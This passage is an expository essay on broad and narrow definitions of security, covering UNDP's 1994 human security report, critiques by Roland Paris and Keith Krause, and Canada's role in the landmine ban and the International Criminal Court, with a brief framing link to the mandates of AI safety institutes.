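# Broad and narrow definitions of security: human security, the responsibility to protect, and the mandates of AI safety bodies

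## What makes a definition of security broad or narrow

Human security is the idea that security policy should protect people, and not only states and their borders. The term came into wide use when the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) *Human Development Report 1994* counted hunger, disease and pollution as threats to security alongside violence. Governments soon split, with Japan favouring this broad definition and Canada and several like-minded countries preferring a narrow one that dealt only with violence. In 2005 UN members agreed on the responsibility to protect (R2P), which is narrower still. It commits them to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, first at home and then collectively.

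Governments now face a similar choice about AI. Since 2023 several have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, and they must decide which harms these institutes should work on. An institute that covers everything from biased hiring software to AI systems that help people make biological weapons has a very different job from one that covers only the weapons. Governments can learn from some thirty years of experience with such choices in human security, but the words "broad" and "narrow" need to be defined more clearly first.

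### Security as the protection of states

For most of the twentieth century, governments and scholars of international relations used "security" to mean the security of states. Jester (2022), in *International Security*, describes the traditional idea as the survival of the state with its current borders and its sovereignty, meaning its right to decide how to govern inside them. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The concept of security* (1997), names political independence and territorial integrity as the values that national security has traditionally covered. The same two values appear in Article 2 of the United Nations Charter of 1945, in which members promise not to use force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state".

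In practice the idea narrowed further during the Cold War. Baldwin complains that specialists treated an issue as a security matter if military force was relevant to it and filed it under "low politics" if not. This usage is relatively recent. The development scholar Des Gasper, citing the historian Emma Rothschild, notes in *The Idea of Human Security* (2010) that for centuries people applied the word only to individuals. Advocates of human security can therefore claim, with some justification, to be reviving an old meaning.

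People dispute the definition of security partly because governments invoke security to do things they could not otherwise justify. Baldwin mentions suspending civil liberties, making war and moving resources on a massive scale. Treating an issue as a security matter, which scholars call securitisation, has both benefits and risks. A health minister who gets an epidemic onto the security agenda may win money and attention, but may also find soldiers enforcing the quarantine.

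### Where the two freedoms come from

The debate still centres on two phrases from the 1940s, "freedom from want" and "freedom from fear". President Franklin D. Roosevelt used both in the "Four Freedoms" State of the Union address on 6 January 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War. Roosevelt asked Congress for money to arm the countries already fighting, and looked forward to a world founded on these two freedoms and on freedom of speech and worship. Freedom from want meant economic understandings that would secure a healthy peacetime life for the inhabitants of every nation. Freedom from fear meant cutting armaments worldwide until no nation could attack a neighbour.

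"Freedom from fear" and "freedom from want" no longer mean quite what Roosevelt meant by them. The fear he had in mind was of invasion, and his remedy was for states to reduce their arms. In the human security debate, freedom from fear means protection from violence and repression, including by one's own government. The narrow version of human security covers only this freedom, while the broad version adds freedom from want, meaning protection from deprivation such as hunger, disease and poverty. Roosevelt's speech already used "security" in both a military and an economic sense. He opened with threats to American security from abroad, then listed "security for those who need it" among the basic things people expect of their economy, and went on to ask for wider old-age pensions and unemployment insurance.

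That August Roosevelt and Winston Churchill put the two ideas, safety for nations and freedoms for people, in one sentence of the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of aims for the post-war world. They hoped for a peace that would let all nations live safely within their own boundaries and let all people live out their lives "in freedom from fear and want". In October 1946 President Harry Truman told the UN General Assembly that the search for lasting peace rested on Roosevelt's four freedoms (Truman Library, 1946). Two years later UN members wrote freedom from fear and want into the preamble of the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*.

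Gasper (2020), in *Human Security*, reads these texts as the founding rationale of the UN, and quotes the historian Paul Kennedy's summary that military security without economic improvement was "short-term and futile". This seems an accurate account of what the founders said, but they gave the UN weaker powers to address want than to keep the peace. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council can issue binding orders to keep the peace, while on economic, social and health questions the General Assembly may start studies and make recommendations. Later campaigners for a broad definition of security had to work with that arrangement.

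In the 1980s, three international commissions tried to widen the idea of security, in part by arguing that money spent on the arms race could go to fighting poverty and disease. They were led by Willy Brandt of West Germany (1980), Olof Palme of Sweden (1982) and Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway (1987).

### Four questions inside one word

Arnold Wolfers defined security as the absence of threats to acquired values, meaning things one already has and wants to keep. Baldwin later reworded this as a low probability of damage to acquired values, which extends the definition to earthquakes. A building code makes earthquakes less deadly without making them rarer, and under Baldwin's wording that counts as more security. Baldwin also lists what a speaker may need to specify: security for whom, for which values, how much of it, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period.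 Each answer can be broad or narrow independently of the others.

The disputes after 1994 are mostly about four questions: who is to be protected, against which threats, by what means, and what duties the definition places on states. The answers make up the scope of a definition of security, or of a mandate, which is the formal statement of an institution's tasks and powers.

Definitions differ in whose security they cover. The usual contrast is between the state and the individual, but some writers mean the human species as a whole. Others speak of "citizen security", which, as Gasper points out, leaves out non-citizens, including many refugees and migrants.

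Most arguments described as being about breadth are about which threats to count. Gasper's 2010 chapter orders definitions from broad to narrow. One near the broad end covers all serious threats to individuals, and progressively narrower ones cover want and fear together, fear alone, and violence alone. The narrowest is that of the international relations scholars Neil MacFarlane and Yuen Foong Khong, who count only threats to physical survival from organised, intentional violence. They exclude climate change because nobody sets out to cause the harm, and they defend the exclusion as a gain in "analytical traction".

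The usual argument for a broad definition compares numbers of deaths. Gasper (2011), in *Concepts of Human Security*, quotes Taylor Owen's comparison, in which communicable disease killed about 18 million people a year and military-style violence killed several hundred thousand. Those figures are good evidence that a definition based on violence misses most premature deaths, but weaker evidence that a security institution should take on disease, since health ministries already exist for that. Baldwin worries that if security covers every value a state holds, the word becomes almost a synonym for national welfare and is nearly useless for choosing between policies. Weakening a concept by applying it too widely is called overstretch.

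A threshold definition is meant to avoid the dilemma by including threats of any kind, provided they are severe enough to endanger the core of human life. The best-known version is in the Commission on Human Security's *Human Security Now* (2003). Gasper describes a way to quantify a threshold, proposed by Gary King and Christopher Murray, which counts the years a person can expect to live without falling below a critical level in any key area of well-being, such as income, health, education or political freedom. Someone who lives to sixty but spends fifteen of those years in extreme poverty would score forty-five. The hard part is setting the critical level, and King and Murray left much of that to local judgement.

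The range of threats a definition covers can vary separately from the range of responses it allows. UN officials describe R2P as "narrow but deep" because it covers few kinds of harm but allows many kinds of response, from diplomacy to military force. The wording on human security that the General Assembly adopted in 2012 is nearly the reverse, since it includes poverty and despair but rules out force. Calling one broad and the other narrow can confuse readers unless the writer specifies threats or responses.

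Duties get the least attention. Baldwin's list includes cost but omits who must act. Gasper adds "secured by whom" and contrasts human security with human rights, whose language implies obligations on states and lets people hold them to account. A definition can be broad on the other three questions without obliging anyone to act.

### A famine, judged four ways

Suppose the harvest fails in a country at peace, and two million people are close to starving. The government denies that there is a famine, turns away foreign food, and accuses the aid agencies of meddling. The leading definitions of security classify this case quite differently.

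| Definition | Whom it protects | Does the famine count? | Means it suggests | Duty on the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional security | The state | No, unless the effects cross borders | Armed forces, border control | None towards its own hungry citizens |
| Freedom from fear | Individuals | Only if violence or repression is part of it | Pressure, sanctions, prosecution, perhaps force | To stop the abuse |
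| Freedom from want | Individuals | Yes, and so does the poverty that came before it | Food, health care, development aid | To feed people or accept help |
| Threshold definition | Individuals | Yes, because it endangers life itself | Whatever protects the core of life | To keep people above the minimum |

The traditional definition of security gives the oddest result. It counts the state as secure because the borders are intact and the government is in full control. The closest thing to a threat is the convoy of food trucks that crosses the border without permission. A neighbouring state might see a threat once refugees start to arrive, but its concern would be its own stability.

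Under freedom from fear, whether famine deaths count as a security matter depends on cause and intention. Deaths caused by drought alone fall outside the definition, but they fall inside it if the government is starving a rebellious province or its soldiers shoot people who try to leave. Real famines rarely fit only one of these cases. Gasper cites the historian Mike Davis on the late nineteenth century, when climatic shocks and planned neglect by colonial regimes together left tens of millions dead. Evidence of intention is also hard to get, because it is in the files of the government that is refusing the food.

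Freedom from want avoids this difficulty because it covers hunger whatever the cause. But it also covers ordinary rural poverty in dozens of countries, so it gives little help to an official deciding where to spend a single relief budget first. The threshold definition is more useful here. Gasper treats famine as a prime example of a lack of human security and includes chronic malnutrition that weakens people's capacities, but leaves out milder shortfalls. However, Gasper wants each political community to settle the details of the threshold through its own reasoned debate, and in this case the people who control the political community deny that anyone is starving.

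So two of the four definitions clearly count the famine as a security problem. Neither determines whether anyone may deliver food against the government's will, which depends on means, duties and the rules of the UN.

### What the UN can and cannot do

All UN members sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, it may discuss almost anything and make recommendations. Important questions need a two-thirds majority. Its resolutions do not bind member governments, except on the budget. The Assembly sets the UN's budget and decides how much each member pays, and a member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote. In the famine case, the Assembly could urge the government to open its ports, and the government could ignore the request.

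Texts without legal force can later become law. UN members adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a recommendation. In 1966 they turned its contents into two treaties, which came into force in 1976 and bind the states that ratify them.

The Security Council has fifteen members and far stronger powers. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. If the Council determines that a situation threatens the peace (Article 39), it may impose economic sanctions (Article 41) or take military action (Article 42). The founders expected states to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal. None did, so the Council authorises willing governments to use force on its behalf. Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, does not prevent these enforcement measures.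 The Council could therefore decide that the famine threatens the peace and order the government to let the food through.

The Security Council needs nine votes to act, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a resolution authorising force in Libya passed in 2011 even though Russia and China abstained. A permanent member can block action over a famine in an allied country, however broadly the Council defines security.

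A government can also support a cause by paying into a voluntary trust fund, which UN staff manage for a stated purpose outside the regular budget. Japan has done this for human security. The sponsor avoids a budget fight with 192 other members, and the fund can pay for projects quickly. However, the sponsor usually has a large say in what the fund supports, and it can stop paying. A fund also wouldn't help much in the famine, because its projects need the consent of the government of the country where they take place.

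### Six signs of a concept's fate

Ministers can praise a concept for years without acting on it, so their speeches are a poor guide to whether it has succeeded. Six other signs are easier to check.

The most visible form of agreement is a text whose wording governments have accepted by vote or by consensus. It shows that enough of them found the wording acceptable, possibly because it was vague. Legal duties are much rarer. They exist when a treaty or a binding Security Council decision requires a state to act or to refrain from acting, and a state that ignores one is breaking the law.

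Money and staff show whether anyone is working on the idea between conferences. The source of the funds matters as much as the amount, because a line in the regular budget is harder to cut than one donor's gift. What the staff are allowed to do also matters. The UN's Human Security Unit, for instance, began in 2004 as a very small office that, according to Gasper, was responsible for funding projects but not for research or strategic thinking.

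The most important sign is whether a definition is used in actual decisions, but this is also the hardest to establish, because officials often attach a fashionable phrase to a choice they have already made. Gasper suggests a good test, asking whether people would have reached the same conclusion without the language of human security. For many decisions nobody can answer that with confidence. Sometimes, though, governments are on record arguing over whether a case fits the definition, and then the definition clearly has some influence on the decision.

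The last sign is that the concept survives after its sponsor loses interest. Most concepts of this kind start with a sponsor, often a single foreign minister or generous government, and while the sponsor is active it is difficult to tell whether the concept's strength comes from the idea or from the backing. This becomes clearer when an election or budget cut eventually ends the backing.

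## The 1994 UN report that defined human security broadly

The idea of human security began with a UN official, Mahbub ul Haq, before any government took it up. Haq, an economist and former finance minister of Pakistan, had launched UNDP's annual Human Development Reports in 1990 to judge countries by how people live as well as by national income. In 1994 he was special adviser to the head of UNDP, James Gustave Speth, and worked with a small staff under Inge Kaul. The consultants included Amartya Sen, the leading economist of famine, and two specialists on the arms trade. Gasper (2011), in *Pioneering the Human Development Revolution*, presents Haq as an example of effective leadership in making development more ethical. In *The Context and Objectives of the Social Summit*, Social Watch, a network of citizens' groups, describes a more political motive, saying that UNDP wanted to regain influence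 it had lost to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

Haq's team wrote the 1994 report for the World Summit for Social Development, planned for Copenhagen in March 1995. The Cold War had just ended and military budgets were falling. The team estimated that cuts since 1987 had saved $935 billion, and complained that it was hard to tell where the money had gone. In the foreword, dated 16 March 1994, Speth wrote that the views were the team's own and not necessarily those of UNDP or its member governments. That independence let Haq make radical proposals, but it also meant that no government had agreed to them.

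### The definition and its seven categories

The UNDP report briefly defines human security as safety from lasting dangers such as hunger, disease and repression, together with protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions" to everyday life. The second part extends the definition to people who are not poor, such as a car worker in Germany who is about to lose a job.

Haq's team distinguished human development, which meant widening people's choices, from human security, which meant that people could make those choices safely and with some confidence that today's opportunities would still exist tomorrow. The team added that prevention costs less than later intervention, and that force cannot bring about human security.

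UNDP's field offices had also asked people what made them feel secure. A shoe-mender in Thailand mentioned having enough for the children to eat. A schoolgirl in Ghana wanted to walk the streets at night without being raped. Haq's team wanted a single concept to cover both answers and divided it into seven categories.

| Category | What it means | A threat the UNDP team listed |
|---|---|---|
| Economic security | A basic income, from work or a public safety net | Unemployment: more than 35 million people were seeking work in industrial countries in 1993 |
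| Food security | Physical and economic access to basic food | Hunger: some 800 million people went hungry |
| Health security | Protection from disease and access to care | Infectious and parasitic diseases killed 17 million people a year in developing countries |
| Environmental security | A healthy physical environment | Dirty water: about 1.3 billion people lacked clean water in 1990 |
| Personal security | Safety from physical violence | Domestic violence: husbands beat an estimated third of wives in developing countries |
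| Community security | Membership of a group that gives identity and support | Ethnic conflict: more than 14,000 people had died in Sri Lanka since 1983 |
| Political security | Life in a society that honours basic human rights | Repression: Amnesty International found torture, disappearances or similar abuses in 110 countries |

Human Development Report 1994 defines only one of its categories, personal security, by physical violence, although it also discusses ethnic killing under community security and torture under political security. It lists war between states, the main subject of traditional security, among the threats to personal security, along with others such as street crime, child abuse and suicide. Even this category extends beyond violence, since it also covers traffic accidents.

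The team also drew up a separate list of six threats that cross borders: population growth, economic inequality, migration, environmental damage, drug trafficking and terrorism. Migration is an odd choice, because migrants are often among the least secure people in the world, yet they are presented here as a danger to others. Haq's team wanted to reduce the pressure to migrate through trade, investment and jobs, but a government that accepts migration as a security threat may well prefer to use border guards instead.

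### What the Copenhagen summit did with the proposals

Haq's team saw the world social charter as a global counterpart to the New Deal in the United States and the welfare state in Britain. Their sample text called the right to food "as sacrosanct as the right to vote". They wanted the UN to estimate the cost of the goals, set timetables and monitor progress. The leaders at Copenhagen instead adopted a declaration with ten commitments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–12 March 1995* (1995) noted that this was the first time political leaders had committed to eradicating poverty worldwide. However, they set no international deadline and arranged no global monitoring, so each government would choose its own targets.

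The 20:20 compact was the most practical of the proposals. Developing countries were spending 13% of their budgets, or $57 billion a year, on basic education, primary health care, safe water and family planning. Donors gave these purposes 7% of their aid, about $4 billion. Raising both shares to 20% would bring the totals to $88 billion and $12 billion. The extra $39 billion a year roughly matched the team's estimate of the cost of meeting basic targets in every country within ten years. Governments would not need new money, because they could move it from armies and loss-making state companies.

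The original proposal for the compact would have bound all countries. It met considerable opposition within the regional groups, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and survived only in a voluntary form. In the United Nations' *Programme of Action of the World Summit for Social Development*, delegates asked for a mutual commitment between "interested" countries to allocate 20% on average. Norway, the Netherlands, the Philippines and several other countries declared their support.

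Haq's team presented the global human security fund partly as a way to use savings on arms to make people safer. They wanted governments to cut military spending by 3% a year, with rich countries paying 20% of the savings into the fund and poor countries 10%. But by the team's own figures, arms savings would have provided only a small part of the fund's money.

| Source | Estimated yield per year, 1995–2000 |
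|---|---|
| Savings on arms | $14 billion |
| A 0.05% tax on currency transactions | $150 billion |
| A tax of $1 on each barrel of oil, and its equivalent on coal | $66 billion |
| Development aid | $20 billion |
| Total | $250 billion |

New global taxes would have supplied more than four-fifths of the total. The largest was a version of the tax that the economist James Tobin had proposed to discourage currency speculation. At Copenhagen, President François Mitterrand of France backed a tax on financial transactions, but delegates set the idea aside. They also deleted a proposal by developing countries for an International Fund for Social Development, the proposal in the negotiations that most resembled Haq's fund. Delegates kept only a request that UN bodies consider "new and innovative ideas for generating funds".

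The target for military cuts also had little success. In the United Nations text, governments agreed to reduce excessive military spending "as appropriate" and "consistent with national security requirements". The traditional idea of security therefore limited how much governments had to do for the new one. Costa Rica, which has no army, formally objected that the language was too weak.

Finally, Haq's team wanted an Economic Security Council of about 22 countries that could decide on poverty, unemployment, migration and other threats. No country would have a veto, but decisions would need separate majorities of industrial and developing countries. The team admitted that this would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify.

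Of the leaders' speeches that Earth Negotiations Bulletin summarised, only Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson's called for such a council. Carlsson already supported the idea, having co-chaired the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group that was recommending a similar body. Delegates decided to look at ways to strengthen the existing Economic and Social Council, but deleted a passage that would have had it evaluate responses to economic and social crises.

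There is little evidence that the breadth of the definition caused these results. The negotiators' main disputes were about debt, aid, workers' rights and national sovereignty, and the concept of human security hardly seems to have come up. A June 1994 draft, the United Nations' *Outcome of the World Summit for Social Development* (1994), opened with a reference to "collective and individual security" instead. Governments accepted what they could carry out at their own discretion and rejected what would tax or bind them. They would probably have resisted a fund of $250 billion a year even if it had been for malaria alone.

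The fund's breadth may still have made it harder to defend. Haq's team proposed that it deal with drug trafficking, terrorism, nuclear proliferation, disease, pollution, natural disasters, ethnic conflict and refugees, among other things, so a finance minister could reasonably object that its limits were unclear.

### Roland Paris's objection

The political scientist Roland Paris turned this kind of doubt into a general argument in *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), which calls the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". Definitions such as UNDP's include everything from physical safety to psychological well-being, so it is hard to think of a serious misfortune that would not count as a threat to human security. Researchers also cannot easily ask whether poverty makes people insecure if poverty is already part of the definition of insecurity.

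Paris then considers how policymakers could use the concept. Ministers have limited budgets, so they need a way to decide which worthwhile goals come first. Advocates of human security instead value its inclusiveness, and in practice treat all the goals on the list as equally valid. The concept therefore doesn't help a minister choose between a vaccination programme and a peacekeeping mission, because it implies only that both matter.

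Paris argues that human security remains a vague term because the vagueness is useful. It holds together a coalition of middle-sized powers, development agencies and campaign groups that want to move attention and money from military matters to development. A sharper definition would drive some of them out, so they have a reason to leave the term as it is. As a result, the term works well as a slogan but is of little use for research or policy.

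Paris doubts that a narrower definition would solve the problem, because someone would still have to justify what it includes. Gary King and Christopher Murray's measure of years lived above a threshold, for instance, has no indicator of violence, which most people would expect a measure of security to include.

Paris does find the term useful as the name of a research field. Scholars could classify security research by whose security it concerns and whether the threats are military. "Human security" would then be the label for research on military and non-military threats to societies, groups and individuals. Such a label would not need to rank anything by importance.

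The claim about the coalition is the weakest part of the argument. Haq's team wrote its long list in 1994, before there was much of a coalition, so the coalition cannot explain why the list was long. It might explain why the list stayed long, but Canada, one of the coalition's leading members, did shorten it, objecting that the breadth of UNDP's definition made the concept unwieldy as a policy tool. The point about priorities doesn't depend on anyone's motives and is much harder to answer.

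### Do the replies give a way to set priorities?

Defenders of the broad definition reply that threats are linked, so a narrow definition hides causes. The best example in the UNDP report is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. Bengal had no overall shortage of food, and its grain supply per person was 9% higher than in 1941. But wartime spending had pushed up prices, and farm labourers could no longer afford to eat. The colonial government did little to stop hoarding, and in October, with 100,000 sick and destitute people on the streets of Calcutta, it still denied that there was a famine.

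An analyst who looked only at the war, or only at the harvest, would have missed this famine. That is a good reason to study threats together. But a government may still be unable to protect people from all of them at once, and the links between them can make it harder to set priorities, since supporters of almost any programme can claim that it helps with everything else.

Haq's team did suggest a way to choose, which was to act early because prevention is cheap. UN operations in Somalia cost more than $2 billion in 1993, and the team suggested that a similar sum spent on development ten years earlier might have averted the crisis. This is a guess, and other figures in the report count against it. In 1980 Somalia was spending five times as much on its armed forces as on education and health combined, and much of any extra aid might therefore have freed money for the army.

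To help governments see crises coming and act early, the team proposed indicators of food supply, jobs and incomes, human rights abuses, ethnic conflict, inequality and military spending, while admitting that precise measurement was impossible. They named eight countries already in crisis: Afghanistan, Angola, Haiti, Iraq, Mozambique, Myanmar, Sudan and Zaire. Rwanda appeared only in a longer list of countries that needed more attention. The genocide there began on 7 April 1994, three weeks after the date on Speth's foreword. In Mozambique, the peace agreement held. Two cases are not much of a test, and the team offered its list only as an illustration, but indicators of this sort seem better at finding countries in trouble than at identifying which one needs help most urgently.

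The other main reply is that deprivation kills far more people than violence does. The team put deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases at 17 million a year, close to the figure in Taylor Owen's later comparison with war. In South Africa in 1993, a violent year as apartheid was ending, road accidents killed 10,000 people, three times as many as political violence. International terrorism killed 816 people in its worst year between 1968 and 1992.

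Not all the figures are reliable. Haq's team wrote that more than three million women a year died from causes related to childbirth, while the World Health Organization estimated about half a million. But even large errors would not change the overall comparison between disease and war.

Unlike the argument about links, the death toll does produce a ranking, with infectious disease near the top but much of UNDP's own list near the bottom. Job insecurity and the loss of traditional languages rarely kill anyone directly, so a defender of the broad definition who relies on deaths has in effect adopted a narrower one. Deaths also measure the size of a problem, whereas a minister needs to know how much good the next million dollars would do. According to Gasper, Kofi Annan took a different approach as UN secretary-general, declaring disease, destitution and environmental destruction to be as great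 a threat to peace as terrorism or nuclear proliferation. But calling all the threats equally great repeats the habit that Paris criticised.

Gasper and Gómez (2014), in *Evolution of Thinking and Research on Human and Personal Security 1994-2013*, offer a better answer. They want researchers to alternate between broad studies, which compare all the threats that people face in a particular place, and narrow studies, which examine the worst of them in depth. Priorities then come from the research and can differ between districts. This is a sensible way to work, and it would have helped in Bengal. But it treats human security as a method of inquiry, which is close to Paris's proposal to make it the name of a research field, so an official dividing a budget between countries would still need some other rule.

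In an earlier working paper, Gasper argues that a concept like human security has several uses, including giving people a shared language, guiding evaluation, focusing attention in policy design and motivating action. That seems right, and it explains why Paris and the defenders of breadth often fail to address each other's arguments, since a loose term may be good for motivating people but bad for evaluating their programmes.

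Defenders could also point out that national security does not set priorities either. Arnold Wolfers called it an ambiguous symbol as early as 1952, and governments have used it to justify almost anything. Defence ministries, budget committees and general staffs decide between tanks and submarines. Human security had no comparable body. The proposed Economic Security Council might have become one, and the failure of that proposal may have mattered more than the length of the list. The 20:20 compact shows that Haq's team could set priorities, since it put a few basic services ahead of everything else. It justified them by cost and basic need, grounds that development economists already accepted, so the argument relied little on the word "security".

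### UNDP's work after Haq

UNDP led work on the idea only briefly. Haq wrote a short paper, *New imperatives of human security*, in 1995, soon returned to Pakistan, and died in 1998. Governments, chiefly those of Canada and Japan, then took over much of the leadership. In 2013, the openDemocracy article *Back to future for human security* said that UNDP appeared to have given up on developing the concept.

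That was too pessimistic, since some UNDP offices had kept using it. UNDP's *Arab Human Development Report 2009*, for instance, organised its whole study around human security. UNDP's global *Human Development Report 2014*, which dealt with vulnerability, took up the 1994 definition again. It used human security to examine how easily people could lose the progress they had made, a more modest role than Haq had in mind.

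UNDP returned to the subject at length in February 2022 with a special report, *New Threats to Human Security in the Anthropocene*. The report estimated that more than six in seven people worldwide felt moderately or very insecure even before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that insecurity had risen in some of the richest countries. This supported Haq's view that security does not always improve with development. In 2003 the Commission on Human Security had recommended that governments protect people and empower them to protect themselves. The 2022 report added a third strategy, solidarity, meaning that people and countries should recognise how much they depend on one another for their security.

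UNDP's 2022 report has a chapter on digital technology, alongside chapters on violent conflict, inequality between groups, and weaknesses in health systems. It discusses cyberattacks, harm on social media, automated decisions that discriminate against people, and unequal access to new technology. Haq's team had been much more optimistic about computers in 1994, and listed the "informatics revolution" among the achievements of the previous fifty years. UNDP could add the new threats without changing the original definition, because that definition includes sudden and hurtful disruptions of daily life, whatever their cause, and a cyberattack that closes a hospital is plainly one.

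The report recommended, among other things, that governments protect human rights online and share the benefits of new technology more widely. These aims are reasonable, but a health ministry must still decide for itself whether to spend its next million dollars on protecting hospital computers or on hiring nurses.

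## Canada's "freedom from fear" policy and the landmine and criminal court treaties

Canada promoted human security more actively than any other government while Lloyd Axworthy was foreign minister, from January 1996 to October 2000, and it changed what the term meant. Axworthy's first version was fairly broad. In *Canada and human security* (1997), he counted aid, democratisation and respect for human rights among Canada's contributions to human security in developing countries. By 1999 the ministry had narrowed its focus to violence. In a concept paper that year, it argued that UNDP, by concentrating on underdevelopment, had largely ignored the insecurity that comes from violent conflict. Officials still accepted freedom from want, but they regarded it as a long-standing goal of aid policy, which a separate agency ran, so the foreign ministry could concentrate on war and repression.

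The wars of the early 1990s explain much of the change. Canadian peacekeepers had served in Somalia, in Bosnia and in Rwanda, where a Canadian general commanded the UN force that failed to stop the genocide. The government had also cut its armed forces and aid budget to close a large deficit, so it needed a foreign policy that relied more on persuasion than on spending. An article in *Peace Magazine*, written from the government's side, openly said that the agenda "plays to our advantage". A democratic, bilingual and multicultural country could recommend tolerance with some credibility, and a good record in international institutions would help it win over other governments. The narrow definition also suited Axworthy's foreign ministry, which knew how to negotiate treaties and had little to do with health care or farming.

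Critics doubted that much of this was new. Hampson and Oliver (1998), in *Pulpit Diplomacy*, pointed out that human rights, peacekeeping and support for international institutions had been Canadian policy for decades. The policy also allowed for military force. Axworthy supported NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and sponsored the commission that coined the term "responsibility to protect". *Lloyd Axworthy's legacy* (2001) gives him much of the credit for settling a long Canadian debate about overseas conflicts, with Canada choosing both to fight and to keep the peace.

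### Krause's case for the narrow version

Keith Krause, a political scientist in Geneva, carefully defended Canada's choice in *Human Security: An Idea Whose Time Has Come?* (2005). He also directed the Small Arms Survey, a research project on guns and other light weapons, so he had a professional stake in one part of the narrow agenda.

Like Roland Paris, Krause thinks the broad version is a shopping list, but he adds a useful test of asking what changes when someone attaches the label to a problem. Calling illiteracy a threat to human security adds nothing to what people know about schools. The label sometimes does harm. Western European governments that viewed migration as a security matter treated migrants as a danger to national identity, even though most economists thought Europe's ageing societies needed migrants to help pay for pensions. UNDP's own list of cross-border threats included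 migration, which invited the same mistake.

Krause argues that violence makes a coherent subject. He draws on Thomas Hobbes and Max Weber, who saw controlling force as the first job of a state and the condition for everything else it does. An official who starts from freedom from fear therefore has a connected set of questions to ask, such as who commands the police, who supplies the guns, what happens to child soldiers when the fighting stops, and whether anyone will try the people who ordered the killing. These questions lead to policies such as police reform, controls on small arms, programmes to return child soldiers to civilian life, and support for an international court.

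Rwanda is the main example. In the early 1990s, aid agencies considered it a success because it received a great deal of aid and its economic and social indicators were improving quickly. Security was outside their mandates, and they expected development to bring peace more or less by itself. They also regarded a government's treatment of its own citizens as an internal affair. After the genocide, some of them adopted a "security first" approach, which means making an area safe before investing in it.

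Rwanda is good evidence that aid officials should ask about violence, but weaker evidence that the narrow definition of security is better than the broad one. Haq's team had included human rights abuses, ethnic conflict and military spending among its warning indicators, so officials using the broad definition could have asked the same questions. The agencies that missed the danger were using neither definition.

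Krause also acknowledges two difficulties. Most of the narrow agenda strengthens the state, by training its police or disarming its rivals, yet he considers the state one of the main threats to people's safety. Governments that get too far ahead of others also tend to return to traditional security policy, as he had already seen at times in Canada and Norway by 2005.

### Banning one weapon

The narrow version's most celebrated achievement is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. These mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close, and they can remain active for decades after a war. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first dealt with the problem through an existing UN convention on conventional weapons. Its members took decisions by consensus, so any military power could block a ban. Their review ended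 in May 1996 with tighter rules on how armies could use mines, but no ban.

Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October, and fifty took part. Axworthy closed the meeting by asking them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Few delegates had expected this, and some of Canada's allies were annoyed.

The talks that followed, known as the Ottawa process, dealt with a single weapon, which the negotiators defined by what sets it off. Because they did not have to agree on a theory of security or on which other weapons were inhumane, they could more easily agree on strict duties. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey, lists these duties. A government that joins must immediately stop using, making, storing and transferring the mines. It has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its mined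 land, and it must help to care for survivors if it is able to. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from any of the rules.

The talks also took place outside the consensus forum. Austria wrote the draft, and governments had to endorse the aim of a total ban to take full part in the final negotiations. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 did so. At the last conference, in Oslo in September, a two-thirds vote could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, where mines helped defend the South, and for a nine-year delay. Under consensus rules, the other governments would have had to give way or go home without a treaty, but in Oslo they refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty.

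Campaigners took part throughout the negotiations. At Oslo they could speak but not vote. They commented on drafts, brought mine survivors to meet delegates, and told journalists which governments were trying to weaken the text. The short deadline helped them because opponents had only fourteen months to organise. Foreign ministers also knew that the press would cover the December ceremony in Ottawa and that absent governments would be listed. In October 1997 the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize, which made staying away more awkward.

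A treaty written by willing governments doesn't bind the unwilling ones, which in this case included the countries with the largest stockpiles. Some smaller states also made their membership conditional on what other countries did. Armenia, which has not joined, supported the landmine ban at the signing conference but was waiting for a similar commitment from neighbouring countries (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025).

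### A court for the worst crimes

Canada and its partners used much the same approach for the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. Canada chaired a like-minded group of about sixty governments, and a coalition of several hundred campaign groups followed every stage of the talks. The final conference ran in Rome from 15 June to 17 July 1998. With no agreement in sight, the Canadian diplomat Philippe Kirsch, who chaired the main committee, put together a compromise text. He presented it on the last day as a package to accept or reject as a whole, and the delegates adopted it by vote.

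The court's scope was harder to settle than the landmine ban's because delegates had to define dozens of offences and decide when the court could act. They made it a court of last resort, which takes a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to. But they also allowed it to try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, including citizens of countries that have not joined. The United States objected strongly to that rule in 1998, and it has caused most of the court's present troubles.

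| | Landmine ban | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 18 September 1997, in Oslo | 17 July 1998, in Rome |
| First support | 122 signatures in Ottawa, 3–4 December 1997 | 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions |
| In force | 1 March 1999 | 1 July 2002 |
| Main absentees | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| How a member leaves | Six months' notice, but a country at war stays bound until the war ends | One year's notice, and the court keeps its cases on earlier crimes |

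### What the label added

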